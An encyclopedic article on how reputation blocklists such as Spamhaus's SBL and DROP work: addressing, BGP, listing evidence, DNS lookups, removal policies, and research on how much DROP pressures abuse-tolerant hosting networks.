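# Reputation blocklists such as Spamhaus as pressure on abuse-tolerant networks

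## Internet addresses, networks and the origin of blocklists

A reputation blocklist is a privately run list of internet addresses, networks or domain names whose traffic its publisher advises others to refuse. Mail administrators use such lists mainly against spam, and network operators use them against phishing, malware and the servers that criminals use to control hijacked computers. The best-known publisher is the Spamhaus Project, a non-profit organisation with no legal power over the networks it lists. A listing can still cut a hosting company (a business that rents out servers) off from much of the internet, and in time drive away its customers, because many other networks follow the same list. This pressure depends on how machines on the internet are numbered and how separate networks pass traffic to one another.

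### Addresses and prefixes

Every device on the internet needs an IP address, a number that other machines use to reach it. Engineers built the first blocklists for IPv4, a version of the numbering scheme with 32-bit addresses, written as four numbers between 0 and 255, such as 192.0.2.99. IPv4 has 2^32 possible addresses, or about 4.3 billion. The newer version, IPv6, uses 128-bit addresses, which makes too many to list individually.

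Networks get their addresses in contiguous blocks called prefixes, which engineers write with a slash followed by a number. RIPE NCC's *Understanding IP Addressing and CIDR Charts* explains that this number is how many leading bits all addresses in the block share. The remaining bits can vary, so an IPv4 prefix with *n* after the slash holds 2^(32−*n*) addresses.

| Prefix | Bits free to vary | Addresses |
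| --- | --- | --- |
| /32 | 0 | 1 |
| /24 | 8 | 256 |
| /16 | 16 | 65,536 |

A smaller number after the slash therefore means a bigger block. Blocklisting 192.0.2.99/32 affects one server, while blocklisting 192.0.2.0/24 also affects the 255 other addresses in its block, which may belong to unrelated people.

Five regional registries hand out blocks of IP addresses: ARIN in North America, RIPE NCC in Europe, the Middle East and Central Asia, APNIC in Asia and the Pacific, LACNIC in Latin America and the Caribbean, and AFRINIC in Africa. A registry allocates a block to a provider, which may pass part of it to a customer, who may rent out smaller pieces. The company in the registry's records can therefore be two or three contracts away from whoever runs the server. IPv4 addresses are also scarce. The registries' unassigned pools have been running out since 2011, as Huston notes in *BGP in 2025*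 (2026), and a newcomer now mostly has to buy or lease addresses from existing holders. A prefix with a bad reputation is worth less in that market.

### Autonomous systems, transit and peering

The internet is made up of separately run networks called autonomous systems (ASes). Each has its own number, and its operator decides how it routes traffic. A hosting company, a university or a mobile carrier may run one. A count dated 17 October 2026, posted to RIPE's *routing-wg* mailing list, found 79,532 ASes in the global IPv4 routing table. Only 11,176 of them carried traffic for other networks.

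Autonomous systems learn how to reach one another through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). A network announces its prefixes to its neighbours. Each neighbour compares the new path with those it already has, keeps the best one, and announces that path to its own neighbours with itself as the next hop. If a path disappears and the network has no alternative, it sends a withdrawal. There is no master copy of the routing table, and Huston stresses that every network sees a slightly different version. BGP also has no central authority that could order a prefix off the internet, so a prefix becomes unreachable only to the extent that individual networks stop carrying it.

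By convention, most networks ignore announcements of address blocks smaller than a /24, so a host cannot in practice announce a single address to the world. This is why, of the 1,083,516 entries in the October count, 689,958 were /24s, only 702 were /25s and none was smaller.

A transit provider, or upstream, charges other networks to carry their traffic to and from the rest of the internet. In peering, two networks exchange traffic between their own customers, usually without payment. A small host typically buys transit from a few companies and loses its connection to the internet if all of them drop it, so transit providers are an obvious place to apply pressure. Targeting the host's AS number is less effective, because the host can get a new one from a registry in two to five business days and move its prefixes there, according to CISA's *Bulletproof Defense* (2025), guidance that the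 US cybersecurity agency issued with eight partner agencies.

### One packet from a rented server to a mail server

Suppose a spammer rents the server at 192.0.2.99 to send mail to a university. Before it can deliver any mail, the server must set up a connection with the university's mail server. The spammer's server sends a short opening packet, the university's mail server replies, and the spammer's server confirms. Several parties could stop the opening packet along its route. It crosses the host's network and passes to the host's transit provider. It may then cross another network or two (paths in the October count averaged 4.7 autonomous systems) before it enters the university's network through a border router and reaches the mail server.

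1. The host can suspend the server or block its outgoing mail. This is the most precise remedy, since the host knows which customer rents the machine.
2. The transit provider can discard traffic for the prefix, or end its contract with the host. The second course hits every customer the host has.
3. The university's border router can refuse all traffic from the prefix, as Spamhaus's DROP list advises for the worst networks. It can also discard the replies. Routers choose a path by destination, so Packet Clearing House's *MAPS RBL BGP Cisco Config FAQ*, a tutorial from 2000, had the router treat each listed prefix as a destination that leads nowhere. The opening packet still comes in, but the reply never gets back and the spammer never gets to send the message. The sending machine also has to keep one of its limited transmission buffers open until it gives up.
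4. The mail server can look up the connecting address on a blocklist and reject the connection. Web traffic and everything else from 192.0.2.99 still gets through. The check costs little compared with scanning a whole message for viruses, which is why Spamhaus' *Frequently asked questions* recommend doing it during the connection.
5. A spam filter can accept the message and count the listing as one factor in a score.

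The host and its transit provider earn money, directly or indirectly, from the sender, while the university earns nothing and has to deal with the spam. Blocklists mainly serve networks like the university's, which have good reason to refuse the traffic but no contract with the spammer to cancel.

### Abuse complaints and the hosts that ignore them

The university can also ask the host to act. An abuse complaint, or abuse report, is a message informing a network that one of its addresses has sent spam, attacked a machine or served illegal content. By convention it goes to a mailbox named "abuse" at the network responsible for the address. The host can then ignore the report, notify the customer and wait, help to fix the problem, suspend the server, or stop serving the customer (Bijmans, van Eeten and van Wegberg, *Tickets to Hide*, 2026). Industry guidelines for handling reports are voluntary.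 Some jurisdictions oblige a host to evaluate reports, and the European Union's Digital Services Act gives priority to those from officially designated "trusted flaggers", but a host can evaluate a report and decide to do nothing.

Hosting companies often make more money by ignoring outsiders' complaints about their customers. Reading reports takes staff time, and suspending a server ends its rent. A host that reliably ignores complaints can even advertise this to people whom other hosts have thrown out.

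Bijmans and colleagues had rare access to a hosting company's internal records, which Dutch financial investigators copied in a 2020 raid. They matched nine years of incoming reports with the notices the company sent to its customers, and found more than 1.3 million reports and a little over 9,000 notices. That is about one notice for every 140 reports, though one notice may have answered many reports about the same server. Fewer than five members of staff dealt with thousands of customers. The company tended to respond to reports of child sexual abuse material and spam, but mostly not to reports of copyright infringement or port scanning (probing machines for open services).

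The company paid attention to spam even though the industry's own guidelines rank it as a low priority, below phishing and malware. The most likely explanation is that, as the study also found, the company reacted to threats to its business, such as blocklisting, the loss of peering and police inquiries, but it easily ignored complaints from individuals. This evidence comes from one company, and the pressure did not close it. In 2025 it was still operating, and its network was still on Spamhaus's lists.

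An abuse-tolerant network ignores complaints about its customers or is slow to act on them, whether by neglect or by design. A bulletproof host does so by design. CISA defines it as a provider that "knowingly and intentionally markets and leases their infrastructure to cybercriminals". It can promise them safety because it does not deal in good faith with complaints, subpoenas or court orders. Some bulletproof hosts answer every takedown request by demanding burdensome paperwork. Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues, in *Platforms in Everything*, list the businesses that this kind of hosting supports: phishing, botnets (groups of hijacked computers), floods of attack traffic, spam and counterfeit pharmacies. Their evidence came from the seized records of MaxiDed, a bulletproof host that police had shut down.

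It is hard to tell from outside whether a provider is careless or criminal. Even an honest provider will have many abusive addresses if it is large. Reselling makes intent harder still to judge. Bijmans and colleagues cite work by Sumayah Alrwais and colleagues, who found that in 2016 only 19.7% of the addresses on Spamhaus's blocklist were in blocks that the service provider managed directly. The other 80.3% were in blocks that a provider had passed on to someone else, so the original provider may not have known what its tenant was doing.

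A mail administrator deciding whether to accept a connection does not need to know whether the host tolerates abuse deliberately, since the spam arrives either way. The host's intent matters more for what pressure can achieve. A negligent host will clean up once ignoring complaints costs more than handling them, but a bulletproof host sells to abusive customers, so cleaning up would mean giving up its business.

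### From the Realtime Blackhole List to Spamhaus

In the 1990s, network operators who were fed up with a spamming network each blocked its traffic with filters they maintained by hand. Internet engineers Paul Vixie and Dave Rand began keeping a list of addresses that had sent them spam or otherwise behaved objectionably, and word of it spread. Levine (2010), in *DNS Blacklists and Whitelists*, dates the start to 1997. Vixie, writing on CircleID, puts it in the mid-1990s, which is plausible because the Packet Clearing House tutorial drew on a router configuration from January 1997. The list became the Realtime Blackhole List (RBL), run by the Mail Abuse Prevention System (MAPS).

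At first, subscribers received the RBL over BGP. Their routers accepted the listed prefixes as routes and discarded the matching traffic, as described above. A sample session in the tutorial shows 4,291 prefixes. In 1997 an operator on the mailing list of NANOG, the North American Network Operators' Group, asked for a plain copy to review before blocking anyone. The operator had once had to exempt a nearby internet provider from Vixie's list because local users were probably writing to people there. Vixie refused because listed parties had already threatened legal action and he wanted to be able to revoke an entry in real time "without anyone else's participation".

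A BGP feed cut off all traffic with a listed network and required a router that could accept the feed. On 3 October 1997 Eric Ziegast, a system administrator at Vixie's company, converted the router list into records in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of names, and wrote a four-line rule that let a mail server consult them. Vixie recalled in *History Question* (2008) that Ziegast disliked rejecting everything from a listed network when rejecting only its email would do. Levine had credited the invention to Rand and Vixie, but corrected the record in *RFC Errata* (2010) at Vixie's request.

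The DNS version, the first public DNSBL, soon overtook the BGP feed. It was so effective against fixed spam sources that spammers began relaying their mail through other people's poorly secured servers. New lists appeared to catch those servers, and by 2012 Lewis and Sergeant reported more than 700 public lists in *Overview of Best Email DNS-Based List (DNSBL) Operational Practices*. The original RBL feed eventually became a commercial service of the security company Trend Micro, according to Vixie's *Global Blackhole Service* (2009).

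According to Spamhaus' *Beyond spam*, Steve Linford founded the organisation in London in 1998 because he was annoyed by the spam reaching his inbox on a houseboat. In 2001 Spamhaus launched the Spamhaus Blocklist (SBL), which uses Vixie's technology and relies on manual investigations by its researchers. The organisation has since moved to Andorra and extended its lists to phishing, malware and ransomware. Spamhaus says it now protects 4.5 billion users.

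Neither MAPS nor Spamhaus could directly block traffic between two other networks. As a former MAPS employee explained in Spam Resource's *Ramblings about MAPS and RBL* (2001), a server refuses mail from a listed site because its administrator configured it to. When operators argued over the RBL in June 1998, one told the critics that nobody forced them to use it, and Falk, in *RBL Update* (1998), added that they could start a list with their own rules. Lewis and Sergeant made it a principle that a list blocks nothing unless someone uses it, that its publisher expresses an opinion, and that each user is responsible for its own filtering.

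An administrator chooses a blocklist once, and from then on the server applies every new entry without anyone looking at it. Vixie, who used Spamhaus's SBL at home for years, called this "a dangerous way to operate one's network", because any mistake by Spamhaus could make his own servers refuse harmless traffic. Publishers hold back because users can leave. After MAPS blackholed MSN, Microsoft's online service, in 1998, Vixie told NANOG that listing anything large always brought mail from subscribers asking "are you crazy?" Probably nobody writes in about an obscure host with a few hundred customers, so this check is weakest when the listed party is small.

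Although mail administrators use the list voluntarily, a listed host cannot appeal to every one of them, and most will not know that they are refusing its mail. The host has to satisfy the list's publisher or sue, as some listed companies have done.

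## How an address is listed, looked up and removed

Spamhaus publishes several lists of IP addresses, each based on different evidence. The spammer's rented address, 192.0.2.99, could be on more than one of them, while a home broadband customer's address may be on one without having sent any spam. Outsiders know the process mostly from Spamhaus itself, which explains lookups and removals in detail but is deliberately vague about what triggers a listing.

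### Evidence

A spam trap is an email address that no real person uses, so any bulk mail it receives is unsolicited. Senders mostly hit traps by mailing purchased, rented or harvested lists, according to Spamhaus' *Sender Guidelines*. A honeypot is a decoy machine that looks vulnerable and records whoever attacks it. *What does Spamhaus do?* (Miller, 2021) explains that Spamhaus uses both. Traps and honeypots only catch abuse that reaches them.

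Spamhaus's partners, which are internet providers, government bodies and specialist researchers, run sensors that send it data about connections but no personal information. Spamhaus says it now analyses 7.5 billion SMTP connections a day (SMTP is the protocol mail servers use to exchange messages), up from the 4 billion Miller reported in 2021. With data from many networks, Spamhaus can spot patterns that a single mail server would miss, such as one address that connects repeatedly under different names.

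Researchers and police can identify infected computers by taking over a botnet's domain. Malware on a hijacked machine often uses a domain name to find the server that controls it. Once they have the domain, they can point it at their own server, called a sinkhole, and record the address of every infected computer that connects.

Malware analysis can identify the controlling server itself. Spamhaus processes about 22,000 malware samples a day, and its analysts run malware in isolation to see what it does, including which servers it contacts. Spamhaus Technology, the project's commercial sister company, uses the word "detonate" for this process.

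Human investigators look for what the automated systems miss. Arnold (2024), a Spamhaus investigator, describes this work in *Between input and output*. About 86 IP addresses and 34 domains arrive for processing every second, far too many for people to examine individually. An investigation often starts with a gut feeling, perhaps because the same district of a city keeps turning up or a group of servers has an odd setup. The investigator then has to find concrete evidence that satisfies Spamhaus's listing policy. Police forces also share data from their investigations and takedowns with Spamhaus.

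### Which list an address goes on

Spamhaus keeps some of its criteria secret, but its descriptions suggest roughly this division:

| List | What it contains | Main evidence | Who or what decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spamhaus Blocklist (SBL) | Spam operations, malicious hosting, bulletproof hosts | Human investigation | Researchers |
| Combined Spam Sources (CSS) | Addresses sending low-reputation mail | Mail-flow data, spam traps | Software |
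| Exploits Blocklist (XBL) | Infected or hijacked devices | Sinkholes, spam traps, mail-flow data, records of attacks | Software |
| Policy Blocklist (PBL) | Ranges that should not send mail directly | None needed | Internet providers or Spamhaus |
| Botnet Controller List (BCL) | Servers that control botnets | Malware analysis | Probably software and people |

The automatic lists are much larger and change faster. Spamhaus' *Combined Spam Sources (CSS)* gives the CSS list's normal size as 2 to 4 million listings, with 300,000 to 400,000 new ones a day. Dividing the size by the daily additions suggests that the average listing lasts roughly 5 to 13 days. A CSS listing always results from several events rather than a single suspicious message.

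Spamhaus' Exploits Blocklist (XBL) has about 2 million listings. Many of the people behind the listed addresses are victims, such as someone who installed a "free VPN" app that lets strangers send traffic through their connection. In *Exploits Blocklist (XBL)*, Spamhaus describes the general types of behaviour that lead to a listing, but withholds the precise triggers so that criminals cannot avoid them.

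The PBL lists address ranges, such as those used for home broadband, that should not send mail directly to other people's mail servers. A listing does not imply abuse. Home broadband customers normally send mail through their provider's mail server, so a home device that contacts other mail servers directly may well be infected. Providers can enter their own ranges, and Spamhaus adds others.

The SBL matters most to hosting companies. It has only 30,000 to 40,000 listings, though one listing can cover a whole range of addresses. It includes "snowshoe" operations, which spread their spam over many addresses and domains so that no single address stands out. It also covers servers that send no spam, such as those used to host phishing pages, distribute malware or sell software for harvesting email addresses.

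When researchers create an SBL listing, they email the network or hosting company responsible. Spamhaus files the record under the company that received the addresses from a regional registry and bases its notices and statistics on that name. If a provider leases addresses to a reseller, listings caused by the reseller can therefore appear under the provider's name. Spamhaus sometimes starts with an informational listing, which warns the network without causing anyone to block its mail.

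### A lookup for 192.0.2.99

Spamhaus rebuilds the SBL data every five minutes and distributes it through more than 80 servers around the world. Large email providers keep a local copy of the lists. A smaller organisation, such as the university in the earlier example, can instead query Spamhaus's servers as each connection arrives.

1. The spammer's server connects to the university's mail server from 192.0.2.99.
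2. The mail server reverses the four numbers and adds the list's domain, which gives 99.2.0.192.zen.spamhaus.org. Zen combines all the lists in the table above. The reversal is necessary because an IP address starts with its most general part, while a domain name ends with it.
3. The mail server asks the DNS for the "A record" of this name. An A record normally gives the IPv4 address of a website or other machine.
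4. If 192.0.2.99 is on none of the lists, the answer is "no such name" (NXDOMAIN). If it is on one or more, the answer contains one or more addresses beginning with 127.0.0.

Addresses beginning with 127 are reserved for a computer's traffic to itself, so they never lead to another machine on the internet and can safely serve as codes. Spamhaus Technology's *Available Zones* gives their current meanings:

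| Answer | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| 127.0.0.2 | On the SBL |
| 127.0.0.3 | On the CSS |
| 127.0.0.4 | On the XBL |
| 127.0.0.9 | On DROP, always in addition to the SBL code |
| 127.0.0.10 | On the PBL, in a range entered by an internet provider |
| 127.0.0.11 | On the PBL, in a range entered by Spamhaus |
| 127.0.0.30 | On the BCL |

If the spammer's server is on both the SBL and the CSS, the mail server receives 127.0.0.2 and 127.0.0.3. It can also request a text record that links to an explanation of the listing.

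Answers beginning with 127.255.255 are error messages. Spamhaus' *Using our public mirrors?* (2021) explains that 127.255.255.252 means a typing error in the list's name, 127.255.255.254 means that the query came through a public or unidentifiable DNS server, and 127.255.255.255 means too many queries. Spamhaus gives free access only to small, non-commercial users, and it refuses queries from public DNS servers because it cannot tell how many each user is making. These codes are unrelated to the sender, but a badly configured mail server may treat every answer as a listing and reject all incoming mail.

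Lewis and Sergeant note that some blocklists shut down by listing the entire internet, sometimes without warning, to force administrators to stop querying them. A misspelled list name can also make every address appear listed if someone else owns the misspelled domain and answers every query. Lewis and Sergeant advise administrators to test the lists they use periodically. By convention, a working list includes 127.0.0.2 and never includes 127.0.0.1, so two queries are enough to detect most failures.

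### What the mail server does next

Spamhaus considers it safe for a mail server to reject any connection from an address on its Zen blocklist. The server refuses the message during the SMTP exchange, and the sending side generates a delivery failure notice that should give the reason, so an honest sender learns that something is wrong. If the server instead accepted the message and returned it later, the notice would go to whatever sender address the spammer had forged, which may belong to a stranger.

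Administrators can also use the SBL and XBL outside email, for example to stop spam comments on a blog. The PBL is unsuitable for this because most ordinary website visitors connect from the kind of home address it lists, and Spamhaus warns against using it to block them.

Spamhaus' *Botnet Controller List (BCL)* describes a list of usually 500 to 2,000 addresses, with up to 50 new ones a day. The list is meant for all traffic, and networks most commonly load it into their border routers or firewalls. This protects a network that already has infected machines. An infected laptop at the university, for example, can no longer reach a listed controller to deliver stolen passwords or collect new instructions.

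### Removal

RFC 6471, a set of guidelines by Lewis and Sergeant, is the closest thing to an agreed code of practice for public blocklists. It came out of an anti-spam research group in 2012 and is not an internet standard, so publishers can ignore it. Under the guidelines, publishers may choose any listing criteria, even "spite listings" of people who have insulted them, if they disclose the criteria and stick to them. They should record the reasons for each listing, preferably in public, but may hide details that would help spammers, such as the location of a spam trap.

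The guidelines recommend that listings expire unless the reason for them still exists. Automatic lists can use short expiry periods because they will quickly relist an address if abuse from it resumes. For the same reason, many can offer "no questions asked" removal, which also corrects mistakes quickly.

Spamhaus's automatic lists mostly work this way. A CSS listing generally expires three days after the last detection, and an XBL listing expires some time after the malicious behaviour stops. Whoever is responsible for a CSS-listed address can request removal through Spamhaus's website, within limits, but Spamhaus will relist the address if it detects the problem again. Miller describes an elderly man whose address kept returning to a Spamhaus list because of his doorbell. He and an analyst spent hours finding the cause.

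Spamhaus's *New Feature* (2025) tells owners of CSS-listed addresses to correct their mail server's name and DNS records before requesting removal, and warns that a request is unlikely to succeed otherwise. After a request, the website either removes the address automatically or opens a ticket for Spamhaus's staff.

A user can take a single address off the PBL only if they run a mail server on it and the address is fixed and has correct DNS records. The request must come from an email address at a domain matching the mail server, so Spamhaus does not accept requests from Gmail addresses. The exemption lasts a year, but Spamhaus cancels it immediately if it detects spam. Providers can change the entries for their own ranges at any time.

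BCL removals also go through the website, but Spamhaus asks the host to describe its corrective actions. Spamhaus made this request in a notice to a hosting company about a server linked to the Rhadamanthys malware, and advised all internet users to refuse traffic to or from the address.

Only the internet provider or hosting company responsible for an address can ask for its removal from the SBL. If the spammer at 192.0.2.99 has left and an honest customer now rents the server, that customer has to persuade the host to make the request. Spamhaus wants the problem solved permanently and an explanation of how. For a spammer with a dedicated server, its example of a proper clean-up has the host:

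- disconnect the server;
- delete the spammer's DNS records;
- stop accepting mail on the spammer's behalf;
- remove the spammer's name from the address registration records, or ask the registry to do so.

RFC 6471 permits a publisher to restrict who can request removal but advises against it in most cases, mainly because checking requesters' authority takes too much work. The SBL's restriction stops a spammer from getting an address delisted by making promises to Spamhaus, and it requires the host to deal with the complaint if it wants the address back. It also hurts honest customers whose host does not answer its mail.

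RFC 6471 also says that publishers should answer removal requests within two days and must do so within seven, unless they have already told the applicant that further discussion is pointless. It forbids charging for removal, which Lewis and Sergeant consider uncomfortably close to extortion. Spamhaus charges nothing and calls any third-party offer of paid removal a scam. Spamhaus alone decides every SBL removal, and the RFC does not call for an independent appeal.

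### The 2026 rule on HELO names and reverse DNS

Spamhaus announced on 21 October 2026 that it would start enforcing basic DNS requirements for every address that sends mail, according to Generator Labs' *Spamhaus Now Requires HELO and rDNS*. Spamhaus is phasing in the requirements from November, and an address that doesn't meet them can be listed on the CSS or XBL.

The rule concerns the name that a mail server gives when it connects to another, in a command called HELO (or EHLO in its newer form). Suppose an honest company now rents 192.0.2.99 and its server introduces itself as mail.example.org. To comply, the company needs:

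- **A valid HELO name.** The name mail.example.org must lead to 192.0.2.99 in the DNS, and the server must use the same name each time it connects.
- **A reverse DNS record.** Looking up 192.0.2.99 must return a full hostname, such as mail.example.org. Engineers call this a PTR record.
- **A matching A record.** Looking up that hostname must lead back to 192.0.2.99.

Spamhaus already checked these settings before removing addresses from the CSS. Under the new rule, it can also list a sender because of them. Spamhaus has a practical reason for the change, since missing records and constantly changing names are common signs of a hijacked machine. But careless administration can also cause them, so a company that has never sent spam could now be unable to reach many of its recipients because of a configuration error.

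The same guidelines require senders to have every subscriber confirm their address by clicking a link, and to use three standard methods of proving that a message comes from the domain it names. Spamhaus addresses these rules to everyone who sends mail, including people who have never agreed to its terms or used its lists.

The holder of an address block normally controls its reverse DNS, so a bulletproof host can set up the necessary record for a spammer as easily as a reputable host can for its own customers. Correct records therefore do not prove that a sender is honest, and the rule will probably catch more hijacked devices and badly configured servers than professional spammers.

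## How the DROP lists cut off whole networks

Spamhaus designed most of its lists for mail servers, but DROP, short for "Don't Route Or Peer", covers all traffic. It is a small part of the SBL, and Spamhaus advises networks not to exchange any packets with the prefixes on it. If 192.0.2.0/24 were on DROP and the university followed this advice, the spammer could not reach its mail server, and nobody on campus could open a website hosted in that block.

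### What qualifies a prefix

Spamhaus puts a prefix on DROP if someone has hijacked it, or if professional spammers, cybercriminals or a bulletproof host control it. According to *Stop, DROP, and ROA* (Oliver, Akiwate and colleagues, 2022), a person checks the evidence before each addition.

A network hijacks a block of IP addresses by announcing it over BGP without the holder's permission. This often works because networks mostly trust each other's announcements. Hijackers prefer dormant blocks, whose holders are unlikely to notice. Some also take over the block's registration records. Spamhaus describes squatters who register the holder's abandoned domain name to receive its email, print false letterhead, or lie over the telephone. Returning a stolen block to its owner, often a dissolved company, takes a long time, so Spamhaus lists the whole block in the meantime. It also creates records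 identifying the networks that carry the block's traffic.

Spamhaus sometimes adds networks to DROP without waiting for proof. When a set of dormant networks suddenly reappeared through several small Ukrainian companies, Spamhaus judged the routes unlikely to be legitimate and listed almost all of the networks until their owners clarified the situation. The risk of harm was fairly low because address blocks that have been dormant for years have few users to cut off.

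Spamhaus's terms of use for DROP exclude any address space under the control of a legitimate network, even if well-known spammers persistently use it. A large cloud provider with hundreds of spamming customers therefore stays off DROP, although Spamhaus may list many of its addresses on the SBL. Spamhaus would add the /24 surrounding the spammer at 192.0.2.99 to DROP only if the host was itself a criminal business or had stolen the block.

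A prefix leaves DROP automatically when Spamhaus removes its SBL record, and Spamhaus re-evaluates the listings daily. The list is short, with 1,562 entries according to Whisper Security's *Spamhaus DROP*, or about one for every 700 prefixes in the global routing table.

### The merger with EDROP, and the lists for IPv6 and AS numbers

From 2012 to 2024 Spamhaus published two lists, DROP and EDROP. DROP contained prefixes that, according to the registry's records, had been allocated directly to the criminal operation. EDROP, the extended list, contained sub-allocations, which are pieces of a larger block that the registry had allocated to someone else. Spamhaus expected most organisations to use both lists but kept them separate for operators who wanted only DROP, the "safer" list, particularly for routing decisions.

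The distinction stopped being useful as IPv4 addresses ran short and criminals came to lease them mostly from brokers. Spamhaus (2024) announced that it would merge the lists on 10 April 2024 and consider only whether professional criminals or bulletproof hosts were using the addresses, not how they had obtained them. The EDROP file still exists, but the copy that Spamhaus (2026) published on 18 November 2026 contains only a note pointing to DROP. Spamhaus's FAQ and terms of use still include the old rule about direct allocations, so an operator who reads only those could think DROP is narrower than it is.

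Leasing also makes an outdated copy of the list more dangerous, because an honest company can lease a block a month after a criminal tenant leaves it. Spamhaus warns that anyone who loads the list into a filter and never updates it will eventually block innocent networks.

DROPv6 is the equivalent list for IPv6 ranges. ASN-DROP lists autonomous systems (ASes) that criminals control or have hijacked. Spamhaus revived it in September 2023 with a new algorithm. In *The return of the ASN-DROP*, Arnold (2023) explains that a list of prefixes isn't always enough because some networks announce a prefix for a few hours, send spam from it, then withdraw it and move to another. Refusing every route from the AS blocks the next prefix before anyone has listed it. Arnold also describes an attack in which somebody rerouted a supplier's clean addresses during scheduled downtime to get past filters that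 trusted them. The traffic never arrived because the carrier involved was on ASN-DROP.

A bulletproof host can also evade a block on its AS number by getting a new one within days. CISA adds that these hosts often spread their servers across several ASes, making up only a small part of each, so blocking a whole AS can cut off legitimate traffic. ASN-DROP therefore suits networks that are criminal throughout and helps little against a host that rents space inside a respectable one.

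### Firewall rules, router filters and the BGP feed

A network can apply DROP in a firewall. A Linux script in Spamhaus's FAQ creates four rules for each listed prefix. They discard packets that the machine receives from the prefix, packets it sends to the prefix, and packets it forwards for others in either direction. This blocks the spammer's first packet and, as with the BCL, cuts infected machines on campus off from botnet controllers in the listed range. The firewall also logs the infected machines' failed attempts, so the university can see which ones need cleaning. The rules don't protect computers outside the firewall.

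A border router can discard packets much as a firewall does. It can also ignore any BGP announcement of a listed prefix, such as 192.0.2.0/24, so that it has no specific route to that prefix and does not pass one on to its neighbours. Route filtering is less thorough than packet filtering, because packets from the prefix can still arrive, and replies can still leave if the router has a default route or a route to a larger block that contains the prefix.

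The remaining method is a feed from an AS that Spamhaus runs, which announces the DROP prefixes and the botnet controllers on the BCL. A subscriber's router discards all traffic to those destinations. Like the original RBL, the feed stops replies rather than incoming packets, so it does not stop a one-way flood unless the router also checks where packets come from. Its main advantage is that changes arrive automatically. With the downloadable file, someone has to set up and maintain the updates, though Spamhaus says that once a day is enough for most networks because the list changes slowly.

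### One network's protection and a host's isolation

When the university applies DROP, it protects its own staff and students. The listed host loses access to one university and will probably not notice.

The effect is much larger if the host's transit provider refuses the route, because everyone who reaches the host through that provider loses contact with it, including networks whose administrators have never heard of DROP. A host with other transit providers stays reachable through them, so isolating it requires all of them to refuse the route, even though each may be earning money from the host.

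Spamhaus strongly encourages backbone networks to use DROP, including the "tier-1" networks, which can reach the whole internet without buying transit. It also suggests a less drastic use, in which transit providers look up a prospective customer's suspicious addresses before signing a contract to carry them. Criminals dropped by one provider often look for another, and turning them away is easier than disconnecting them once they are paying customers.

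The 2018 case of Bitcanal, a company accused of repeated hijacking, shows how much transit matters. *AS205869, AS57166* (2018), a post on the NANOG mailing list, describes Bitcanal as "kicked from essentially the whole Internet". The poster had publicly pursued the companies connected to Bitcanal one by one, and later regretted the "hamfisted" approach. Such a campaign depends on someone with the time and temperament to run it, while a transit provider that filtered on DROP would act on every listing.

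### How many networks use DROP

Few organisations disclose which blocklists they use. Li, Akiwate and colleagues, in *Clairvoyance* (2021), found a way to test this from outside. It relies on an identification number in the header of every IPv4 packet. Some older systems, including Windows up to version 7, take this number from a single counter that rises by one with each packet they send, whoever the recipient is. The test has three steps:

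1. The researchers send a packet to the target machine and note the number on its reply.
2. They send another packet with a forged sender address, so that it appears to come from an address on a blocklist. If this packet gets through, the target replies to the blocklisted address and its counter rises by one.
3. They send another packet from their own address. If the number on the new reply directly follows the earlier one, the target sent nothing in between, so something blocked the forged packet. If there is a gap, the packet got through.

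Li and colleagues ran the test in December 2019 on 222,782 machines in the United States, using nine popular free blocklists. In each of three runs, they sampled 25 addresses per list, choosing addresses that appeared on no other public list they tracked. They counted a machine as protected by a list only if the machine blocked every valid sample from that list in all three runs.

| Blocklist | Machines | Autonomous systems |
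| --- | --- | --- |
| DROP | 4,142 | 50 |
| EDROP | 1,272 | 25 |
| DShield Top Blocklist | 223 | 18 |
| Any of the nine | 4,253 | 77 |

DROP was by far the most popular of the nine lists, but it protected only 1.9% of the machines, in 50 of the 3,371 autonomous systems in the sample. Another 21.2% of machines blocked at least one listed address without consistently following any of the nine lists. Some of these networks may use commercial lists with similar contents, and others block particular countries or providers. Two universities confirmed that the inferences about which lists they used were correct.

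Li and colleagues treat their figures as a lower bound, because their criteria were strict and their method only works on quiet machines, mostly with old software, whose owners probably care less about security than most. The test also misses networks that let packets in and block only the replies. They did not consider this a major problem, since security companies had told them that most customers block incoming traffic. But a router that drops traffic addressed to listed networks blocks only the replies, so the test could have missed networks that used Spamhaus's feed in this way. The true share in 2019 was probably higher than 1.9%, though it would have to be many times higher before a listing alone could isolate a host.

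In the study, every machine protected by EDROP was also protected by DROP, but only 31% of those protected by DROP were also protected by EDROP. If that was still true when the lists merged in 2024, most DROP users began blocking sub-allocated ranges that day without deciding to.

### What happened to 712 listed prefixes

A listing could still affect a host if its operators or transit providers reacted. Oliver and colleagues followed 712 prefixes that Spamhaus added to DROP between June 2019 and March 2022. They compared daily copies of the list with data from RouteViews, a University of Oregon project that records the routing tables of participating networks, called peers. They could also read the SBL record explaining the listing for 526 of the prefixes, and they sorted those prefixes mainly by keywords such as "hijack", "snowshoe" and "hosting". They left 45 prefixes out of the main analysis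 because they came from two unusual cases of alleged fraud involving AFRINIC addresses. Those 45 contained 48.8% of the address space on the list, so the results describe typical listed prefixes better than typical listed addresses.

Within 30 days of listing, 19% of the prefixes had disappeared from the routing data. The share was 70.7% for hijacked prefixes and 54.8% for unallocated ones, which no registry had given to anyone. Most of the other prefixes belonged to networks that had obtained them legitimately and were using them for abuse, as bulletproof hosts do, and few of those disappeared.

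Oliver and colleagues write that the listing "may have caused" the withdrawals, and acknowledge that their data cannot prove it. They had no comparable group of hijacked prefixes that Spamhaus had not listed. Some hijackers plan to use a prefix only briefly, so many of these routes might have disappeared within a month anyway. Routing data also doesn't show who withdrew a route or why. The hijacker may have given up, the transit provider may have acted on a complaint, or the rightful holder may have noticed. Even if Spamhaus did prompt the withdrawals, the cause may have been its SBL rather than DROP. Every prefix on DROP is also on the SBL, which far more mail servers consult, and a stolen block is of little use to a spammer once those servers reject its mail.

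It is easier to explain why legitimately allocated prefixes stayed up. A bulletproof host has paid for its addresses, has customers who rent servers on them, and faces no other holder demanding them back, whereas a hijacker has invested little in a stolen block and can try another. Spammers have to get mail into well-defended servers, but the phishing pages and botnet controllers on a bulletproof host need to be reachable only by their victims, most of whom are probably on networks that do not apply DROP.

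Three RouteViews peers appeared to be refusing routes because of DROP. They provided what should have been full routing tables, but the listed prefixes were missing. Oliver and colleagues contacted all three, and the one that replied confirmed that it filtered prefixes on the list. The researchers had not expected any network to do this. With so few networks filtering routes, the practice can hardly account for the withdrawals on its own.

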